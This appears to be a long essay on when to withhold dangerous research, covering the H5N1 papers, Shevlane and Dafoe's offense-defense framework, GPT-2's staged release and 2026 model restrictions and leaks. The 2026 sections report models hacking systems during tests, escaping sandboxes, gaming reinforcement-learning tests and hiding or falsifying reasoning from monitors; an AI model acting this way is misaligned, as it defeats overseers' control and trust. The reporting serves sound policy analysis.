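In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker has written a repair, called a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, quote an AI researcher who put the usual delay at around a month. The maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Because the finder will eventually publish, the maker also has a reason not to put off the work.

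This routine does not suit every flaw. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world by hand. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such weaknesses within the trade, accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

### Bird flu

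H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. *Science* was considering his paper, and *Nature* was considering a similar one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin.

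The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing both papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the NSABB had no legal power over the journals. On 20 December the government asked the journals to follow the advice. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. In January about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 experts favoured publishing the papers in full, according to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

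The board reviewed revised versions in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12–6 vote to publish the results and methods in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought neither mutated virus was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's was, and that his paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, but the minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

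Fouchier's paper appeared in *Science* in June 2012, about eight months after the board first reviewed it. The government had wanted to give the full details to selected scientists in the meantime, but had no system for doing so. The board said there was a "critical need" for one, and that oversight should begin early in a research project instead of when a manuscript is ready. By the time the board advised on Fouchier's paper, he had told a conference that the experiment worked.

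### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe tried to work out why publishing a dangerous result improves security in some fields and harms it in others. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. Their answer depends on the following questions:

| Question | Publication favours attackers if | Publication favours defenders if |
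|---|---|---|
| Who would have the knowledge anyway? | Defenders would, but attackers could not discover it or get it from one another | Attackers would, but defenders would not |
| Who can use it? | Attackers can understand it and need little else, or can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack | Defenders can act on it, while attackers would still need skills or resources they lack |
| Will people look for a fix? | Few will | Many will start once they know of the danger |
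| Is there a fix? | The weakness is fundamental, or the attack is undetectable or overwhelming | A small change removes the weakness, or detecting the attack is enough to stop it |
| Will the fix spread? | Many people must replace equipment or change their habits | One organisation can install it for everyone, or it is cheap and easy to adopt |

Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

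Publication matters most to people in the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what a developer releases. A scientific insight helps experts who were close to discovering it, code helps less capable groups, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off, though Shevlane and Dafoe give none. Suppose that harm is proportional to the number of attackers who know of a weakness multiplied by the share of targets exposed to it. Without publication, a share *p* of attackers learn of the weakness and nobody fixes it. After publication, every attacker knows of it, but a fix leaves only a share *u* of targets exposed. Publishing reduces harm if *u* is smaller than *p*. If half the attackers would have found a software flaw anyway and a patch reaches 90%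 of users, publishing cuts the harm by 80%. If half would have found a flaw in locks that 95% of owners never replace, publishing nearly doubles the harm.

### A flaw, a text generator and a self-improving AI

Attackers may well find a software flaw without help, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. If someone publishes a program that exploits the flaw, even unskilled people can use the program to attack. But the software's maker can fix the flaw completely and can often send the patch to everyone automatically. These conditions favour publishing the flaw once the maker has had time to prepare.

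The conditions for publishing are less favourable for a model that generates convincing text. A government's propaganda agency might be able to build its own, but many smaller groups could not, and they would benefit from published code or weights. The defenders include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably discover the important ideas anyway. No software patch can stop readers from trusting fluent writing. Warnings may help them spot false articles but may also make them distrust true ones.

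Software that detects machine-written text is only a partial fix. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people defend against fake news. When they filtered out the articles a detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering. A platform that uses a detector might also flag ordinary people's writing by mistake. On balance the framework suggests caution about releasing such a model, though how much depends on what people can do with it, which researchers have since tested.

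Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss self-improving AI, but they suggested that their questions could also cover people who use a technology carelessly. If a laboratory had written the code for a self-improving system but did not yet know how to make it safe, few others could have written that code, though a close rival might do so soon and a government might steal it. The Goldilocks zone would contain few individuals, but it would contain companies and states that have large data centres and lack the decisive ideas.

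The best reason to publish the code is that more people would look for a fix, but nobody knows beforehand whether they would find one in time. Even if they did, no one could install it on every copy. Users accept most software patches because they lose little by installing them, whereas a safety method that slowed the AI down, as in Bostrom's example, would put anyone who adopted it behind those who did not. The formula also does not hold here, because one careless holder might be enough to cause a disaster, so a fix that reached 90% of holders could fail even though computer security would count it as a success.

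Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that when harm is unintended, researchers can fix the technology before they publish it. This favours delay, as the pause argument does. However, Shevlane and Dafoe treat whoever decides whether to publish as trying to prevent harm. Anyone who fears the laboratory itself would count it among the possible attackers, and would value publication partly because it gives outsiders a chance to resist.

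### Why openness may protect less in AI

In 2019 AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security. Grover's developers, for example, said that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that such arguments often fail in AI because its misuse tends to exploit how people live and work together. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice, and a software patch cannot change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of risky cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

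AI that finds and repairs software flaws is a good test of this conclusion because programmers can change the flawed code. If a model can find a flaw and write the patch, releasing the model openly might help defenders as much as reporting the flaw would. But the model can also find unreported flaws in many programs at once. Defenders must check, distribute and install a repair for each flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. A patch can also show attackers the flaw in the older version, which some people will still be running.

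When OpenAI released its open-weight models in August 2025, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Anthropic's restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.2 is closer to reporting security flaws privately, because approved defenders get help that the public version limits.

The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. If downloadable models are about three months behind in finding flaws, as they are overall, approved defenders have about three times the usual delay before publishing a single flaw. That may be enough for a company that updates its software automatically, but not for owners of equipment that must be updated by hand. The head start also doesn't help programmers whom the developer has not approved.

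Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Sharing a powerful AI tool can favour defenders when the weaknesses are in software, especially if defenders get the tool first. The rest of their argument still holds, because better patching would not stop a criminal from imitating a chief executive's voice.

### The limits of the comparisons

People remember these four histories because they involved famous scientists, a world war or a public quarrel, so they are a poor sample of decisions about dangerous research. Scientists may have withheld other results so successfully that nobody has heard of them. GCHQ, for example, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret until 1997. Others have presumably published results that looked dangerous but caused no harm. Four cases cannot show how often secrecy works, and nobody can know what would have happened in these four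 if the scientists had chosen differently.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a publication gives away. Someone who had read every fission paper of 1939 still needed uranium, large factories and years of work to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has a finished product. Those who keep the technology secret may also have different incentives. Hibbard argued that rulers have reasons not to use nuclear weapons but would profit from using AI. Ord (2022) suggests treating the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", useful for hints about dangers and strategies but not as a map.

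In all four fields, people had to rediscover a hidden result or find a fix for a published one. Academic cryptographers took four to six years to catch up with GCHQ. If AI systems do much of this work, both rediscovery and repair could be far quicker, and past delays are a poor guide to which would speed up more.

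## Cases in which AI developers held back research or models

OpenAI held back a text generator before Shevlane and Dafoe published their framework, which suggests caution with such systems. On 14 February 2019 the laboratory announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few sentences, GPT-2 could often continue them for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the laboratory would publish a paper and a small version of the model but withhold the full version, the dataset and the training code.

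### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

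In May, OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The last column comes from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found the text.

| Release date (2019) | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Not reported |
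| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructed OpenAI's decision as part of a study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field. The decision began with employees playing with the model. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport, using it to generate fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being alarmed at how good it was. Others had urged Cameron not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. OpenAI acted on samples of text and its employees' reactions to them, since nobody had measured the model's effects in the world. Two months after the announcement, a colleague on the policy team warned Cameron that they had nowhere near enough research to decide well about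 the larger versions.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron thought that if the field kept publishing everything while models were weak, it would not be ready to stop when they became dangerous. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the dangers before Google released such a model.

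### Charges of futility and publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought the delay was pointless. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Others accused OpenAI of advertising itself. One joked on Twitter that the model was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record by 0.8 points on a test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles. Some were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before other scientists could.

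Shevlane thought this suspicion was hard to avoid. A laboratory earns scientific credit for creating a new and powerful capability, but that capability also makes the model risky, so when the laboratory warns about the risk, it sounds as if it is claiming the credit. The joke about the test score was fair in that GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, but the score was a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. Someone running a propaganda campaign would care whether readers believed the text, and OpenAI did not yet have figures on that.

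OpenAI gave away the full GPT-2 model within nine months, so it was not protecting a product. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because employees told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, and it could only work as a symbol if people noticed it.

### Partners and people who wanted to be partners

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside partners. By August it had named four research groups, which were studying people's susceptibility to disinformation, misuse by extremists, the model's biases and ways to detect its output. Partners either signed an agreement not to use the model commercially or could only generate text through a secure connection.

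OpenAI chose which partners could use GPT-2, and researchers who got less access than they wanted had a reason to build their own models. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a smaller version, without access to the weights. The group could not do the research it had planned, so it built Grover, a fake-news model. Two graduate students at Brown University also rebuilt GPT-2 after failing to get access for their research.

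*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would revoke their access.

### Outside attempts to rebuild the model

Within seven months of the announcement, several groups had built something comparable:

| Builder | When announced (2019) | What they built | What they did with the weights |
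|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | May | Grover, with a largest version about the size of the full GPT-2 | Sent the largest to researchers who asked, then published it in September |
| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | June | A copy of the full GPT-2 that turned out to be weaker | Kept them private |
| Nvidia | August | Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters | Kept them private but published the training code |
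| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students | August | A model close to the full GPT-2 | Published them |
| Salesforce | September | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters and easier to steer | Published them |

Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 out of greed, and announced that he would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how propagandists might use it, which worried Leahy but did not stop him. Then Buck Shlegeris of MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Shlegeris thought it was important to establish that a laboratory could take its time over a model it was unsure about, before much more dangerous ones arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and did not want to become famous as the first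 person to break a better one.

The Brown students drew the opposite lesson from their project, which they presented as a test of whether OpenAI's approach could work. They used about $500,000 of free computing, though most of it went to further training runs that did no better than the first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. If he was right, OpenAI was delaying honest researchers more than determined attackers.

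Google's cloud-computing division supported much of this work. It gave free machine time to Leahy and the Brown students, and the Grover and Salesforce teams thanked it for its help. According to Gokaslan, the division wanted researchers to publish work done on Google's chips because others who built on that work would then rent the same chips. After Leahy's announcement attracted so much attention, the division asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

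Other groups followed OpenAI's schedule. The start-up Hugging Face, which strongly supports open source, built its own version and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated but held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. In early 2020 Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model, a decision Cameron attributed to the same concerns. Shevlane estimated that the staged release delayed a malicious person's chance to download a comparable model by about four to seven months. A few groups did publish, and the restraint of many others could not make up for that, as in the calculation about holders.

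Shevlane found that companies could hold back research more easily than universities. Managers at a company can block a paper, and they employ lawyers and public-relations staff who worry about the consequences. Companies can also use this power to suppress inconvenient research. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and Gebru left the company in the dispute that followed. Google said that the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders thought the company wanted to avoid the subject.

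### What OpenAI found by the end

OpenAI published its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and the full model in November. The survey scores in the first table had made it more willing to release the full model. Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions, but by only 0.19 when the size roughly doubled again. This smaller gain mattered because the 774-million version was already public. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item on OpenAI's August report, reported that partners had found GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles.

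Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI nevertheless found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model. People had talked about using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code or instructions for doing so.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If the detector also flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred came from the model, it would correctly flag 95 of every 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be written by humans.

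The lack of known misuse suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than many people inferred from the announcement. It is weaker evidence about the delay, because few people could have misused the full model while OpenAI was withholding it, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. Comparable models had been public for only two or three months. Cameron acknowledged that these releases by other groups also influenced the final decision to end the restriction.

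### Attempts at shared rules

In March 2019, soon after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and other groups, invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests disagreed, but one who had recently designed a major laboratory's review process left keen to explore adding such a check.

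The Partnership also advised Salesforce before it released CTRL. Shevlane found that a draft of the company's paper made this consultation sound broader than it was. The researchers had received a template for thinking about risks, worked through it privately and made their own decision. They then published a model larger than the one OpenAI was still holding back, without contacting OpenAI's policy team. Their review may have made them think harder, but nobody outside the company could have stopped them.

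After two years of workshops and consultations, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to each of three groups:

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more about each paper, including its purpose, possible consequences and computing power; make discussion of consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; praise researchers who identify harmful ones |
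| Conferences and journals | Consider consequences in peer review; set up a separate process for judging risky papers |

The advice to start early matches what the American biosecurity board had concluded from the bird flu papers. The Partnership did not set a level of danger above which researchers should withhold their work. Some of the people it consulted thought scientists need not concern themselves with consequences, others felt responsible but did not know what to do, and many disagreed about how to balance openness against harm. The Partnership warned that its own proposals might create a false sense of security or curtail scientific inquiry.

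Researchers can also avoid peer review by posting their papers online, so anyone may have read a dangerous paper by the time a conference rejects it.

### Hosted access and GPT-3

Some of these disputes became less important with OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, because it was too expensive for a student to copy with a little help from Google. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and took about 124 times as much computation to train. Leahy put his computing bill for GPT-2 at $43,000. If that bill rose in proportion, a copy of GPT-3 would cost about $5 million.

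In June 2020 OpenAI began offering hosted access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its replies. OpenAI could monitor users, cut off their access, and vet companies that wanted to build products. It could also allow some uses and forbid others, whereas with GPT-2 it could only release or withhold each version.

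The API removed the conflict that had driven Zellers and the Brown students to build their own models. OpenAI had not trusted most universities to keep a copy of GPT-2 secure, but the API let researchers experiment with GPT-3 without having a copy. Shevlane found that academics came to use the API in their research, though he thought the arrangement could serve them better. Few of them could have replaced it with their own model, so their use of it shows that they accepted hosted access but is weaker evidence that they preferred it.

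Safety and profit are difficult to separate here because a company needs to control access both to prevent misuse and to charge for use. The API started in about January 2020 as an internal tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Colleagues soon realised that it might be a product, and Cameron mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money" after Microsoft's $1 billion investment the year before. OpenAI's refusal to serve some risky uses is better evidence of concern about safety than its refusal to publish the weights, since turning away customers loses revenue. OpenAI also withheld the weights for much longer than it had with GPT-2, and did not release those of another large language model until August 2025.

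OpenAI also tried to keep attention away from the scientific result. It delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly over worries about AGI, then made the paper long and "dull", with few striking examples of the model's writing. Cameron recalled the strain of waiting while someone else might publish first. The attempt to avoid attention failed once customers began posting their experiments online in July, and GPT-3 became one of the most publicised AI systems yet built.

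Leahy, by then a full-time AI researcher, thought OpenAI should have withheld the finding that larger models worked, rather than GPT-3's weights. Before GPT-3, he said, serious researchers had considered it silly just to make models bigger. OpenAI had shown everyone that this approach was worth pursuing, which he called potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Withholding the weights could not prevent that, because the paper included the finding.

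### From withholding models to withholding methods

MIRI had reached a similar view about ideas before GPT-2 became public. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Shevlane notes that this was largely because MIRI feared accidentally helping others make AI more capable. The institute's leaders made the decision based on an argument about how research spreads.

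MIRI was funded by donations and had no product to protect, so its motive for secrecy is easier to accept than a company's. But secrecy also kept donors and other researchers from judging the unpublished work. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its main private line of research had made too little progress and that it was looking for other approaches. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, or whether outside criticism would have exposed the problems sooner.

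OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results and an account of the model's risks but no details of its size, design, hardware, training data or training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as the reasons. Sutskever, then chief scientist, told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that safety would become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

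That explains the motive unusually clearly, and it fits the plan he had described to Musk in 2016. But GPT-4's report gave evidence only of how people might misuse the model, not of whether knowing its size or design would help them do so. Outsiders therefore could not assess the safety reason for keeping those facts secret. OpenAI did say it planned to show more details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

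Google DeepMind had published many of the field's best-known papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder for them to publish. Researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, and papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic could be delayed six months. The researchers mostly described a commercial policy, meant to stop rivals from benefiting and to avoid making Google's own models look bad. The company reportedly blocked one paper about a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to the company replied that it routinely published such findings after warning the affected developer.

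A six-month wait hinders competitors more than criminals, who can do little with an improvement in training methods. It would also help a developer that wanted time for safety work, so Google could justify the same rule on grounds of competition or safety. The paper on ChatGPT is better evidence of Google's motive, because publishing a flaw would ordinarily help the developer fix it.

Meta later became more cautious about releasing its models openly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source AI would be safer than the alternatives, and that Meta could afford to release its models because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In October 2026, Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and made Muse Spark Open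 available to download.

In his letter, Zuckerberg gave a safety reason but no test result or threshold for deciding which models were too dangerous to release. In his 2024 essay, he had made openness depend partly on Meta's business, so a change in that business would be enough to explain the retreat. Meta's continued release of a weaker model is consistent with either explanation, since that model is both less dangerous and less valuable.

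### Restrictions in 2026

In 2026 developers had more direct evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems and hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped from restricted test environments. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create false online identities and to slip malicious code into an open source project.

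Anthropic decides which organisations qualify for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable, and was still limiting access in December. The arrangement is partly a safety measure and partly a way to sell two products, though Anthropic gives up some sales by refusing customers who would pay for Mythos but do not qualify.

Anthropic has also chosen not to release some of its models. In August it described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Its staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By that account, Model 2 was an ordinary experiment, and the decision not to release it did not imply that it was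 unusually dangerous.

The US Commerce Department took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

A company's wish for profit cannot explain an order that takes its products off the market, but officials may have political or industrial aims of their own, and outsiders could not check the grounds for their decisions. Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that it was hard to build a business around "a moving target". But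 Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, said that under fixed rules, laboratories might tune their models to pass the required tests.

In August, OpenAI voluntarily delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman recalled an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety work, which suggested that the company was also worried about Astra's behaviour. That month, Anthropic judged that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

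On 1 September, about three weeks after the delay became public, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, a possibility it had earlier been unable to rule out. It said it would soon release the model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to reassure investors and governments at once. A delay is more convincing than a statement of concern because it gives competitors an opening. But a three-week delay is a small sacrifice, especially for a company that wants to look responsible before its shares go on sale. The delay is equally consistent with sincere precaution and public relations.

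### Doubts that some models can ever be released

By November, the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI had gone beyond delaying releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

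The employees' doubts came partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test, so it may learn to cheat if cheating lets it pass. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch such cheating. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

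The reports are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common the view is at companies with thousands of employees. But the sources had little commercial reason to say that their employers' best products might be unsellable. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

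One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them, for instance in science and mathematics. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also give a few companies sole use of the most capable systems, which Hibbard and Kokotajlo feared. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's duties begin in training and cover its own use of the model. An unreleased model can still escape from a test environment before anyone outside the company has heard of it, or speed up work on its successor by writing its developer's code.

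## Leaks, thefts and how soon others catch up

A developer that wants to pause must keep its system to itself until it has finished the safety work. In Bostrom's example, the developer needed six months. Yudkowsky considered a pause of a year or two, and doubted that even two years would be enough. The pause can end early if someone leaks or steals the system, or if a rival builds one as good.

### Four escapes

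| Case | What got out | What others could do with it | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, early 2023 | Weights | Run the models and fine-tune them | The training code and data, and a licence to sell products based on the models |
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Ideas about the design of its systems | Learn which approaches OpenAI was taking | Code, weights, data and hardware |
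| Google's AI infrastructure, 2022–23 | Designs for chips and networks, and details of the software that runs them | Copy parts of an AI supercomputer | The chips themselves, and a trained model |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Study and copy the software around the model | Weights |

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let approved researchers download the weights. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as two senators on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained in a letter to Zuckerberg. According to Fortune's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

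People quickly put the weights to use. On 11 March the programmer Simon Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, reported running a GPT-3-class model on a laptop. Two days later Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, described a version that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Stanford group did not need the leak, because academics could get the weights from Meta, but hobbyists needed it to copy the group's work.

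The senators doubted that "leak" was the right word, because Meta had sent the file to an undisclosed number of people with few protections and, they thought, should have expected it to spread. Solaiman considered approved downloads an unreliable barrier for the same reason. Meta kept its policy of open research after the leak, and in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

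Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees that April but kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security, and the company did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, and nobody has publicly traced a rival's product to the stolen discussions.

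In the Google case, an employee named Linwei Ding (not the Ding who modelled safety warnings) took more than two thousand pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. They covered Google's own AI chips, the networking between chips, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. While still at Google, Ding was starting an AI company in China and told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

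In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on all fourteen counts of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. For the thefts, Ding received a day less than a year in prison and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing.

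Someone who stole data-centre designs would still have to get chips manufactured, assemble the machine and train a model on it, so the designs are useless to most thieves. But a government or large company could benefit from them for longer than from a set of weights, because a model is out of date within a year and a good data-centre design helps to train several generations of models.

In late March 2026, Anthropic published an update of Claude Code, its programming tool, and by mistake included a file that led to the complete source code, some 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error. It had made a similar mistake with the same product in February 2025.

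The code was for a harness, the software that connects a model to other programs and gives it instructions and limits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, noted that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness instead of the model, so competitors could use the code to improve their own tools. They could also see Anthropic's plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) listed features that were apparently finished but unreleased, including an assistant that keeps working while its user is away and a way for the model to learn from its earlier sessions.

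Of the four cases, this is the closest to what people feared around 2010, that the source code of an advanced system would reach everyone at once. It did little visible damage to Anthropic's position. Outside developers had already worked out much of how the tool functioned, and anyone who copied it still had to connect it to a model. In December another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the ranking that Raschka used. The loss would have been more serious for a system whose abilities depended more on its code.

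### Whether a laboratory could resist a government

These cases are weak evidence of what a determined state could do, because they involved one hacker, one employee, one careless release and one file that Meta had already handed out. After the intrusion at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on the safety of future systems, warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons it said were unrelated, and disputed many of his claims. Its head of security told the *Times* that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

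Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made a more systematic assessment in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They described five levels of security. Only a developer at the highest level could expect to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and they thought reaching that level would take significantly more investment over the coming years. Developers have improved their security since then, but Anthropic delayed training a recent model while it improved security, which suggests that it did not consider its existing protection good enough.

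Code is easier to copy out unnoticed than weights because it is much smaller. Half a million lines of code take up tens of megabytes, small enough to hide in a routine update. A trillion-parameter model's terabyte of weights is tens of thousands of times larger, so a developer has a better chance of noticing when someone copies it out. Employees can also carry ideas out in their heads, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of leakage imply that a laboratory could stop most of that only by confining its staff.

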